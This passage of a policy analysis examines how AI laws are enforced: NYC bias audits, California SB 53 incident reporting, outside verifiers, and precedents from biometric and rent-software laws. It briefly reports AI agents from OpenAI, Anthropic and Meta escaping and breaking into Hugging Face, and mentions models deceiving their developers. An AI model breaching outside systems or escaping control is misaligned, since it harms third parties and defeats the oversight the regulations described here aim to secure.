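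The rules allow such differences. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they do not specify what access to the software an auditor should get, or whether the auditor should examine the tool alone, the whole hiring process around it, or part of that process. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino list data reliability among the problems their auditing firm, Eticas, had when it built software to help employers comply.

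The Barcelona study in *Applied and Filtered* illustrates how a single overall figure can conceal gaps between women and men. Women made up 51.5 percent of the people registered with the agency and 49.8 percent of those hired, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the ratio for shortlisting was 0.76 for full-time jobs and 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries. *Applied and Filtered* argues that an audit under New York's law would have missed these gaps, but this is only partly right. A New York audit of a shortlisting tool would count the people it shortlisted, not just those eventually hired, though it could still have missed the gaps if the auditor pooled all the jobs.

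### What auditors met when they asked for data

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people between July 2023 and January 2024, most of whom sold audits or related services. The interviewees came from data-science firms, consultancies, law firms and compliance-software companies, along with two self-employed consultants, one person from a non-profit and one from an employment platform. The researchers had sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published audits declined. The interviews cover the law's first months, mostly from the auditors' side.

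Getting data from vendors was one of their main difficulties. The vendor often holds the list of scores and outcomes, and the law does not require the vendor to share it. Some vendors worried about revealing proprietary systems or sensitive information. Two interviewees said that non-disclosure agreements between clients and vendors had blocked access to the data they needed. Another called vendors' cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles" to compliance and reported having to take "a very hard stance" to get the data.

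This casts doubt on the idea that customers' demands will pass through vendors to the company that trained the model. The auditors were asking vendors for a record of results, which is easy to produce. If an employer and its auditor struggle to get that, they are poorly placed to demand a change to the software, and they usually have no contract with the company whose model the vendor rents.

Employers could also be difficult clients. One interviewee said that clients shared little data until the first results pointed to a problem, and then shared more. Another compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, saying that they first insisted they must have supplied the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. Some clients had collected no information on sex or ethnicity and believed that this made bias impossible.

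The interviews also cast doubt on some of the completed audits. The city's rules forbid auditors to guess people's race or sex, but interviewees said that the practice continued, often based on names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were men and half women. An auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so limited that someone acting in bad faith could pick rows with "stellar results". The auditor denied doing this, and the study gives no evidence of how often it happens. Some early audits were done by another department of the same employer, and that department considered itself independent.

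Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. They particularly blamed the narrow definition of an AEDT, which let most companies treat their tools as exempt. But some interviewees saw benefits that a count of web pages would not show. Clients began keeping a single document describing their AI systems, and staff outside the technical teams felt entitled to comment on how the company used them. One auditor told clients that the law was a "golden opportunity" to change their organisations. Several interviewees had a financial reason to see the law as an opportunity, since they also sold advice on responsible AI, which two of them found more profitable than the audits.

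### From employers to model developers

The evidence is strongest for a modest effect on employers. A few dozen organisations published audits that cite Local Law 144, and they very probably would not have published the same tables without it. At least one employer stopped using its tools for New York jobs. *Null Compliance* suggests that the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers consider what their software does and whether they need it. The interviews give this some support, but no one has measured how many employers considered these questions.

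Vendors also responded to the law, though it does not bind them. Groves and colleagues counted 19 audits in their early search, five of them from vendors. Eightfold, which sells software that matches candidates to jobs, had its matching model audited in both 2023 and 2024. A vendor can use an audit to reassure customers in New York, and employers who buy the tool can often rely on the same pooled data. Publishing an audit is the first step on the four-step scale and hiring an auditor is the second, but here vendors took those steps, not model developers.

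It is unclear whether any vendor also made its product fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, while others added newer data. Few identified the version of the tool. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85 between two reports, the vendor might have changed its software, or a different set of people might have applied.

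None of the three studies collected data on model developers. The Cornell team looked at employers' websites, Gerchick and colleagues recorded employers, vendors and auditors, and nobody interviewed was from a company that trains general-purpose models. An audit of the Manhattan bank's screener would name the bank and perhaps the Ohio vendor, but it would not have to name the developer of the model that produced the scores. The larger collection ends in November 2024, so it covers none of the models now on the market.

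Researchers can test a model without waiting for employers to publish anything. *AgentFairBench* (2026) gives AI agents invented profiles whose names suggest different groups, then calculates impact ratios from the agents' decisions. It also checks whether an agent demands more evidence about some groups than others, which New York's audits do not cover. Repeating the test on successive versions of a model could show whether it had become fairer. To credit New York's law for an improvement, a researcher would also need some evidence that the law prompted it, such as a vendor's complaint about an audit result or a developer's explanation of why it changed the model.

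## Who enforces the laws and with what means

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek fines from employers that break Local Law 144, and California's attorney general can seek penalties from large developers that break SB 53. Both depend heavily on reports of violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how well this worked in New York City between July 2023 and June 2025.

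### Test calls and a review of 32 companies

The Comptroller's staff interviewed city officials, read DCWP's procedures, reviewed records of inquiries, and made test calls to 311, the city's public line for information and complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the test calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it concerned. The city's system did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, so nobody could have found them later.

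New York City's website did not explicitly explain how to complain about a hiring tool, and records of the complaints people made lacked details of the allegations and outcomes. Timko and Schmidt call the number of complaints "extremely low" but give no figure. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had not tried to find out why.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits, which it found through work by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. One company may account for several of the 17, and DCWP has not confirmed them. But even if half were mistaken, DCWP would have missed most of the violations.

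DLA Piper reports that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection neither used its formal "Enforcement Workbook" in its reviews nor consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, though it could have done both. A specialist would probably have noticed some of the defects that Gerchick and colleagues found in published audits, such as a group of applicants whose scores came from a random-number function.

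All 32 companies in the review had published something, so it left out employers that had published nothing, where the worst violations are likely to be. The Comptroller's staff looked for such employers by searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for the names of companies that sell or use hiring tools. DCWP can follow such leads without waiting for a complaint, but it rarely has.

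### DCWP's reply

DCWP told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give clearer instructions, track complaints better, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and get help from the technology office. It also agreed to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools.

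The department declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations identified in the audit, though it said it might look at some of them. Lack of money is a fair reason not to inspect thousands of employers, but it hardly excuses missing problems in 32 documents that officials were already reading.

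Timko and Schmidt say that enforcement actions were rare during the audit period and that DCWP did not check whether employers had fixed the problems. Neither their account nor DLA Piper's, both from early 2026, names an employer the city has fined. DLA Piper expects more investigations and higher penalties, but law firms that advise employers have some reason to stress the risk.

### Why so few applicants complain

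Unlike an overcharged shopper, who has a receipt, an applicant rejected by the Manhattan bank has only an email saying that the bank chose other candidates. Local Law 144 requires the bank to tell candidates about its tool, but an employer that ignores the audit requirement may well ignore the notice requirement too. The applicants with the best grounds for complaint are then the least likely to know that software scored them.

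Even an applicant who knows about the tool cannot tell whether it is biased, because an impact ratio compares many people's results and she knows only her own. She can check whether the bank has posted an audit, but if she finds none, she still cannot tell whether the bank gave the score enough weight for the law to apply. A complaint is also unlikely to get her the interview.

DCWP's argument that it has no evidence of widespread non-compliance is weak for the same reason. With a broken telephone line and violations that applicants can't see, the department would receive few complaints whether most employers obeyed the law or ignored it.

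A rough calculation shows which of the city's problems matter most. It assumes that one in 20 employers with an unaudited tool draws a phone complaint in a year, that a quarter of the calls reach DCWP, and that the department recognises one in 17 violations. The one-in-20 figure is a guess and probably too high. The one-in-17 figure comes from the review of published audits, and a full investigation might catch a larger share.

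| DCWP's performance | Employer's chance of detection | Expected fine, if the maximum is $547,500 |
|---|---|---|
| As the auditors found it | 0.07% | $403 |
| Every call gets through | 0.29% | $1,610 |
| DCWP recognises every violation it examines | 1.25% | $6,844 |
| Both improvements | 5% | $27,375 |

Because the cheapest advertised audit costs $1,950, repairing the telephone line alone would not make it worth buying, but better reviews alone would. DCWP has promised both improvements. Even with both, the chance of detection cannot exceed 5 percent, because 19 in 20 of these employers never attract a complaint. Only a search for violations without complaints would raise that limit, and DCWP declined to commit to one.

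Any fines would fall on employers, such as a Manhattan bank, and the company that trained the underlying model might never hear about them.

### California's Office of Emergency Services

SB 53 relies on developers to report on themselves. They submit incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a portal described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The centre handles cyber threats for Cal OES, and the Governor of California (2026) listed an expansion of its role among the state's recent steps on AI and security.

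Members of the public can also report incidents, but few people outside a laboratory would know that a model had deceived its developer. An employee might know, so SB 53's protection for whistleblowers is one of the few ways the state can learn about an incident that a company has kept quiet.

The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the incident form to cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Officials who wanted activity logs or test results would have to ask for them. The act does not empower Cal OES to inspect a laboratory or test a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that Cal OES or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, so the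 state could get outside technical help.

Cal OES is a large agency, but AI is a very small part of its work. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the governor's budget for 2026–27 gave it $3 billion and 1,914 positions. Grants and disaster funding account for $2.4 billion and about 640 positions. Most of the rest goes to emergency management and public safety communications, including the 911 system.

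Totals like these don't show how many people read SB 53 reports, but a cost estimate for another bill suggests the likely scale. In 2025, legislators proposed that the cybersecurity centre write a guide to sharing information about AI threats. Cal OES estimated the first-year cost at about $713,000, according to the California Legislature's *AB 979 (Irwin)* (2025) analysis. That would pay for only a few specialists. The Department of Technology, which reviews SB 53's definitions each year, has its own item for the act on a California Assembly budget agenda.

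The agency's recent record on a large technical project is not encouraging. Cal OES had expected to finish a digital 911 system by 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million. The state has spent $456.6 million on the system since 2019. Cal OES has abandoned the original regional design and now hopes to finish in 2030. The Senate committee's staff wrote that the agency's earlier updates had left out or understated significant challenges. Managing telephone contractors differs from judging an AI company's risk assessment, but both require officials to recognize when a company's account is wrong.

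### What Carnegie says is missing

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, by Ziosi and a dozen colleagues, describes SB 53's approach as "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. The report calls the act a critical first step and says California still has to strengthen the organisations and methods for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

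California has so far trusted companies' disclosures much more than it has verified them. Companies publish their frameworks and send summaries to Cal OES, but no state official routinely tests whether either is accurate. The Carnegie report also lists practical decisions facing the state, such as how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. An agency that demands little detail in the first year will find it harder to ask for more later, because companies will have built their procedures around the easier standard.

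Disclosures in the summer of 2026 showed how little information about AI incidents reaches California. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and days later Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes. The Next Web reported that none of them triggered the state's law, SB 53. OpenAI has since proposed that the law cover models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Its definition would include conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion would very probably have qualified, because the definition does not require anyone to have been hurt.

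Expertise may be harder to find than money. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report, now works at Cal OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped write it, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of its advisory group, has joined OpenAI. The state is recruiting from the same small group of people as the companies it oversees, and the companies can usually pay more.

### The attorney general and New York's new office

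California's attorney general has far more lawyers than Cal OES has AI specialists. The Senate committee's agenda lists 6,093 positions and $1.3 billion for the state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs. Its legal divisions receive $691 million of that and include sections for consumer protection and cybercrime, but they also handle many other matters, including cannabis licences and prison litigation.

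California's attorney general can demand documents and sue developers. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes one such demand, and LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that by mid-November the attorney general had sued the company over the Hugging Face intrusion. Cal OES has no powers this strong. But OpenAI had already disclosed the intrusion itself, so the case doesn't show that the state can discover an incident a developer hides.

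New York put its new office for the RAISE Act in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. That department is used to examining companies that know more about their products than the examiners do. The office can also write its own reporting rules, so it could ask for the activity logs that California's form leaves out. It is unclear how much staff or money the office will have when the act takes effect in January 2027.

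### Registries and demands for documents

A central registry would address null compliance most directly. Every employer above a certain size would file either its bias audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. An employer that filed nothing would be breaking the law whatever software it used, and officials could check the filings against vendors' customer lists.

The objection to a registry is that it depends on people filing complete and accurate information. New York City has had trouble listing even the tools its own agencies use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* describes another report by the Comptroller, from 2026, which found that the city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools. The city was due to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June to examine those tools, and has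 budgeted six positions for it. Private employers would have more to lose from an honest filing than city agencies do, and many would sincerely believe the law does not cover them. A registry works better for frontier developers, because an official can check five or ten companies by hand.

An agency needs staff who can interpret the documents it receives. More power to demand documents would help with employers that file misleading statements, but it would not have helped DCWP with the 32 companies, because the audits were already public and the department overlooked most of their possible defects.

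An organisation that receives a demand for records may not have them. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data from its algorithmic system, and could not give the state's auditors credible, complete and timely figures. Similarly, a Manhattan bank asked for records about a hiring tool might have to ask its vendor in Ohio for them, and the vendor might have to ask the model's developer in San Francisco. Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring developers to share information about a model with whoever evaluates a product built on it. This is one of the few proposals that would give a general-purpose developer a legal duty because somebody else used its model for hiring.

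### Letting applicants sue

A private right of action lets an affected person sue without waiting for an agency to act or depending on its budget. Illinois's law on AI in employment provides this right against employers, while SB 53 provides it only for employees who suffer retaliation. In a private suit, a court can order an employer to hand over records that an applicant could not otherwise obtain.

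Private suits have part of the same weakness as complaints, because an applicant must suspect something before she can sue. Suits also give employers another reason to hide a bad audit or never commission one. A legislature could reduce this effect by requiring employers to file every audit with a regulator, so they could no longer avoid the risk of being sued by keeping bad results private. That would require a registry, which New York City lacks.

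### Outside verifiers

Under the newest proposals, independent verification organisations would do the technical work. These are private bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. The table is based on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American laws and bills in October 2026.

| Law or bill | Who must undergo a check | Who approves the verifier | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | Verifiers need state designation by 2028 |
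| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency keeps a register of auditors | Auditors must register by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody; companies may volunteer | Department of Consumer Protection | Pilot with up to five verifiers, enacted May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | Not specified | From 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Department of Commerce | Introduced July 2026 |

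California will decide who qualifies as a verifier, but developers will not have to hire one. Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor, though it names no body to approve auditors in advance. In Connecticut, verification is voluntary, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. That may attract careful companies, but those that expect to fail can choose not to take part.

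Kalkar and colleagues, who work for evaluation organisations, support verification but doubt that the present arrangements are independent. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges, and disagreements over publishing the findings soon followed. When a developer chooses its evaluator, pays it and decides what it may see, the evaluator can lose its next contract by writing a critical report. Illinois's ban on tying payment to the findings removes only part of this pressure, because the developer still chooses whom to hire the following year.

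Few people are also qualified to work as verifiers, and many of them know one another. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of AI companies. The two groups tend to agree on which risks matter, so verifiers may examine catastrophic risks closely and pay little attention to, for example, how a model ranks job applicants.

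The other difficulty is that developers have limited evaluators' access and sometimes given them very little time. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a verifier should be able to publish a finding of insufficient evidence, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information, and that a separate body should settle disputes over access. They also propose paying verifiers through a common fund, to separate payment from the choice of evaluator. The fund would need rules on who contributes and who distributes the money, and an administrator close to the industry could recreate the conflict of interest.

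In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended mandatory baseline standards for AI companies and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the plan would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These are recommendations, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027. To order a shutdown, the state would need officials who could judge within hours whether a model was dangerous enough to justify it. Outside verifiers could supply some of the evidence, but the state would still have to make the decision.

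## What happened under other city and state rules

New York City has barely enforced Local Law 144, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. Three other groups of city and state technology rules have led to lawsuits or product changes: Illinois's law on biometric data, city limits on facial recognition, and bans on software that recommends rents. These cases are well known because they had such effects, so they show that local rules can have them but are weaker evidence of how often they do.

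### Illinois's biometric law

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to notify people and get their written consent before collecting their fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans. *740 ILCS 14/20* lets anyone "aggrieved" by a violation sue. A successful plaintiff gets $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual losses if they are higher, plus legal fees.

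In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court made it easier to sue by holding that a person needs no injury beyond the violation of the act itself, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary. In that case, an amusement park had scanned the thumb of a 14-year-old on a school trip without notifying him or his parent. Violations are also easy to notice. Workers who scan their thumbs at a time clock know about the scan and whether they signed a consent form, whereas rejected job applicants seldom know that software scored them.

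The same court later held that every scan could count as a separate violation. Reginald Clay sued the Union Pacific railway over about 1,500 fingerprint scans, and at $5,000 each, his claim alone could have reached $7.5 million, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. The fast-food chain White Castle had warned of "annihilative liability", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*. In August 2024, the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method. A federal appeals court applied that limit to cases already pending in 2024 when it decided *Clay* on 1 April 2026, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

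The limit reduces Clay's possible damages for those scans to $5,000. It helps a consumer platform much less, because a company that scans a million people's faces without consent still risks at least $1 billion in damages.

### Facebook and Clearview

Facebook used to suggest names for the people in uploaded photos by comparing their faces with stored templates. Illinois users sued in 2015, and a judge approved a $650 million settlement in February 2021. That November the company said it would shut the system down worldwide and delete more than a billion templates.

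On the four-step scale, this looks like a change to a product beyond the state's borders. The Illinois suit probably contributed, since it had made keeping templates without consent expensive. But the company attributed the decision to public concern and unsettled regulation, and a 2019 Federal Trade Commission order had already restricted its use of facial recognition. It is therefore unclear how much of the change was due to Illinois.

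The link to the Illinois law is much clearer for Clearview AI, which built a face-search database from billions of photos posted online. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several Illinois groups sued under the law in 2020. The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law* describes the May 2022 settlement, which permanently bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals nationwide access to the database. Clearview also agreed not to sell to Illinois government bodies, including the police, until May 2027.

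Money had little to do with this result. The plaintiffs had asked for a court order, and Clearview paid only $250,000 towards their legal costs, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Clearview and ACLU Reach Settlement to Limit Access to Photo Database* (2022). The limits apply nationwide because Clearview agreed to them in the settlement. Illinois could hardly have passed a law on what Clearview sells to a shop in Ohio.

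Clearview gave up less than the terms suggest. In May 2020, while fighting an earlier suit under the act, it had told a court that it was cancelling its private customers' accounts. Its main customers were police forces, and it could keep selling to those outside Illinois. Security Management's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI’s Overall Business* makes this point in its title. The Illinois law did change Clearview's conduct nationwide, but in its sales to private customers, which were not its main business.

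### Features that Illinois users do not get

Other companies have responded to the act by withholding products or features from Illinois. In 2018 Google had a popular app feature that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings, but did not offer it in Illinois or Texas. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois, because the toy recognises its owners' faces. When Amazon introduced a face-recognition feature for its Ring doorbells in December 2025, TechCrunch reported that the company would not offer it in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon.

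These withdrawals are the third step on the scale. They protect people in Illinois from unwanted scans, but they also take the feature away from users who would have consented, and they change nothing for people in Ohio. Withdrawal is also easy for a company like Amazon, which knows where a doorbell is and can switch off one feature there. Clearview had more difficulty excluding people in Illinois, because an online photo of a face does not include the person's home address.

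Many general-purpose models now accept images and voices, and one that measured faces to identify people could fall under the Illinois act. Its developer could block that use for customers in Illinois or train the model to refuse everywhere. In July 2023 The New York Times reported that OpenAI was limiting what its chatbot would say about people's faces, a restriction that was not confined to Illinois. The newspaper noted that identifying people could cause legal trouble in places that require consent for biometric data, such as Illinois and Europe. OpenAI was also worried about privacy in general, so the law may have had little influence on the decision, but this is one of the few reports that connect a state law with the behaviour of a general-purpose model.

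### City limits on facial recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ban does not apply to the companies that make the software. It unintentionally covered the iPhones that city employees carried, which unlock by scanning the owner's face. In December 2019, the city amended the ordinance to let departments keep such phones if staff did not use the feature, and Apple did not have to change anything.

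New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed it for violent crimes in July 2022. Portland went further. From January 2021 it also prohibited private businesses from using it in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels, and let people sue for $1,000 a day. Amazon withheld its doorbell feature from Portland, possibly out of caution, since the ordinance does not appear to cover private homes. This is still a documented case of a company changing a product in a single city.

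Police found ways around the bans on facial recognition. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches for them. None produced a match. The department said the requests had broken the ordinance, but the city did not penalize it. Police in New Orleans went much further. The Post reported in May 2025 that a private network of more than 200 cameras had been scanning the streets for wanted people and sending live alerts to officers' phones, although the city's rules allowed only searches for particular suspects in violent crimes. The police chief had paused the alerts that April, after the newspaper began asking about them.

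In June 2020, within days of one another, IBM left the general facial-recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its software, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress passed a law. The timing suggests they were responding to the national protests over the police killing of George Floyd rather than to city bans. San Francisco's ban was already a year old and had not led any of them to stop selling elsewhere. City bans may have helped make the technology controversial, but nobody has measured that effect.

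A ban on a city's own use of a chatbot would probably affect the chatbot's developer just as little. The developer would lose some subscriptions, and officials could still ask a colleague in another agency to run a query. A condition attached to a large purchase might have more effect, because a developer that wanted the contract would have to meet it.

### Bans on rent-setting software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that the software relied on nonpublic data from competing landlords and had features that limited price cuts. Nonpublic data can show what tenants pay after a free month or another discount, which the advertised rent may not reflect. A landlord whose software uses this data can better judge how much it can charge without losing tenants.

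RealPage replied that banning the nonpublic data would not necessarily help renters, because actual rents are on average lower than advertised ones. The company may be right about the averages, but the complaint was that competitors were relying on one another's confidential information, which they could do whether the figures were high or low.

San Francisco's ban on certain rent-pricing software took effect in October 2024. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists such laws in 13 cities and one county as of August 2026, including Philadelphia, Seattle and Minneapolis. Many of these laws let tenants sue. In San Francisco, a tenant can seek up to $1,000 per violation, and each month in each apartment may count as a separate violation. If so, a landlord that used prohibited software for a year in a building of 100 apartments could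 owe up to $1.2 million, more than twice the $547,500 maximum calculated earlier for an employer under Local Law 144.

### How RealPage changed its product

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed the ordinance on 3 September 2024. The next day RealPage announced it was complying by removing nonpublic competitor data from its recommendations in the city. The same setting was optional for customers elsewhere. The company said its products covered just 10 percent of the city's rental units and that it had no plans to withdraw any of those products.

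This is the clearest case of a city rule changing an AI vendor's product. The change stayed within the city at first, as the theory predicts for a setting that is easy to vary by place. However, RealPage already had a strong reason to build a version without the disputed data, because the Justice Department and eight states had sued it over the same practice on 23 August, 11 days before the board's vote.

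By April 2025 RealPage was describing its software differently. It said the product combined a property's own data with "publicly available rent data from other properties", and did not limit that description to San Francisco (RealPage, 2025). The federal settlement followed on 24 November. According to Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims*, RealPage told clients that the settlement would mean "limited product adjustments", most of which matched existing practice. RealPage may have had reason to play down the settlement, but its April statement suggests that it had already made much of the national change.

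Bisnow's *RealPage Is Ready To Hit Back In The Fight Over Rent Pricing Algorithms* reported that by September 2025 landlords were also demanding that software providers commit in writing not to use competitors' nonpublic data. The article attributed this to local rules, while a lawyer it quoted, who had represented landlords, pointed to the litigation and the federal settlements. Pressure from customers worked much better here than it had for New York's bias auditors, some of whom struggled to get a list of results from vendors. The landlords had more at stake. Tenants had sued about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators along with RealPage, and in October 2026 a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

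City rules alone would probably not have changed the software nationwide. They covered a small part of the market, and RealPage had shown that it could treat one city separately. The federal case and the tenants' antitrust suits threatened the same practice across the country. The cities got a binding rule sooner, though, because the federal suit took 15 months to settle.

### The narrowing of Berkeley's ordinance

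Berkeley passed a broader ban than San Francisco's in March 2025, and RealPage sued the next month on free-speech grounds. A judge declined to immediately block the ordinance (Bloomberg Law, *RealPage Unlikely to Halt City of Berkeley’s AI Rent Pricing Ban*, 2025). The council then postponed the start date to limit its legal costs. After talks with RealPage, the city attorney proposed a narrower text and told the council that adopting it should end the case (Brown, *Amendments to Ordinance Prohibiting the Sale or Use of Coordinated Pricing Algorithms*, 2025). The council adopted it, and RealPage dropped the suit in January 2026.

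The table compares the broad text in the City of Berkeley's *Ordinance No. 7,974-N.S* (2025) with its replacement, *Ordinance No. 7,992-N.S* (2025), and with the federal settlement.

| Subject | Berkeley, earlier text | Berkeley, final text | Federal settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors' public rents | Covered by the definition | Allowed | Allowed |
| Competitors' nonpublic data when calculating a rent | Banned | Banned if less than 90 days old | Banned if competitively sensitive |
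| Competitors' nonpublic data when training a model | No exemption | Allowed | Allowed if at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Reach | Vendors and landlords in Berkeley | Vendors and landlords in Berkeley | RealPage, nationwide |

The earlier text was poorly drafted. According to its findings, it was not meant to prevent software from using public data, but its definition of competitor data included any "information", so RealPage had a reasonable objection to that definition. The final text went well beyond correcting it. It added the 90-day limit and the exemption for training, and it removed the council's finding that the software had contributed to double-digit rent increases.

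The final ordinance requires less of RealPage than the federal settlement does on each of these points. The ordinance still matters because it also applies to other vendors, which the settlement does not bind, and lets tenants sue their landlords.

New York State's rent software law, the first statewide ban, took effect in December 2025. RealPage sued the attorney general on 26 November, two days after its federal settlement, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reported that a federal judge later blocked enforcement, finding the company "marginally" likely to win its free-speech claim. Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reported that the order covers only part of the law and that the attorney general has asked the judge to reconsider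 it.

RealPage complied in San Francisco, where it could meet the rule by changing a setting, and sued in Berkeley and New York, where it argued that the laws banned lawful advice. A model developer might likewise publish a framework or add a filter without much resistance, but go to court over a rule that threatened the product itself.

### One model for every city

A rent recommendation is always for a particular building, so RealPage can apply San Francisco's rule only to apartments there. A general-purpose chatbot often has no information about which city a question concerns. Its developer might give everyone the same cautious answer rather than tailor answers to each city, so a local rule on such answers could affect more people outside the city than the rent bans did. But most of these bans apply only when competitors' confidential data is used. A landlord who asks a chatbot to suggest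 a rent from public listings would not break Berkeley's final ordinance.

How a rule treats training matters more for developers, because limits on training affect the model that every customer uses. Removing a data source from the rent calculation changes one step in running the software, and RealPage could do that city by city. Berkeley specifically exempted training from its ban, while the federal settlement restricts it and also bars models that estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.

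### The laws that produced no famous case

Morgan Lewis's list of 14 local rent laws gives some idea of how much the best-known examples leave out. It connects six of the laws with a lawsuit, including Berkeley's, where the vendor sued the city. Seven others were already in force with no case listed, and the one in Rockville, Maryland, takes effect in January 2027. A law can work without lawsuits if landlords obey it, but nobody has counted how many stopped using prohibited software.

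Even the laws that led to lawsuits did so slowly. Morgan Lewis describes tenant suits in San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Philadelphia. They date from July and August 2026, almost two years after San Francisco's ban took effect, and draw heavily on evidence from the earlier antitrust litigation. The only public enforcement action Morgan Lewis lists is Providence's, against the landlord of a single building. Several of the suits may depend on when each landlord's software stopped using nonpublic data, because vendors had already changed their products.

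A law can go unenforced for years and then lead to a large settlement. Texas has had a biometric law since 2009, but only the attorney general can enforce it, and none brought a case under it for more than a decade. The first suit, filed against Facebook's parent company Meta in February 2022, ended two years later in a $1.4 billion settlement, more than twice what Facebook had paid in Illinois.

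## What model developers published under California's laws

SB 53 and AB 2013 both require developers to publish documents, so anyone can check who complied. What the two laws added is harder to determine, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published some kind of safety framework before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. European rules and an international pledge also called for similar documents at about the same time.

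### Frameworks before and after SB 53

METR proposed published safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write frameworks for severe AI risks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, more than half of them in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

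| Company | Published before the signing of SB 53 | Published afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025; version 3.0 of the older policy, February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024; third version on 22 September 2025 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
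| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | A more detailed framework by June 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework: draft in February 2025, fuller version in August | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 December 2025; revised June 2026 |

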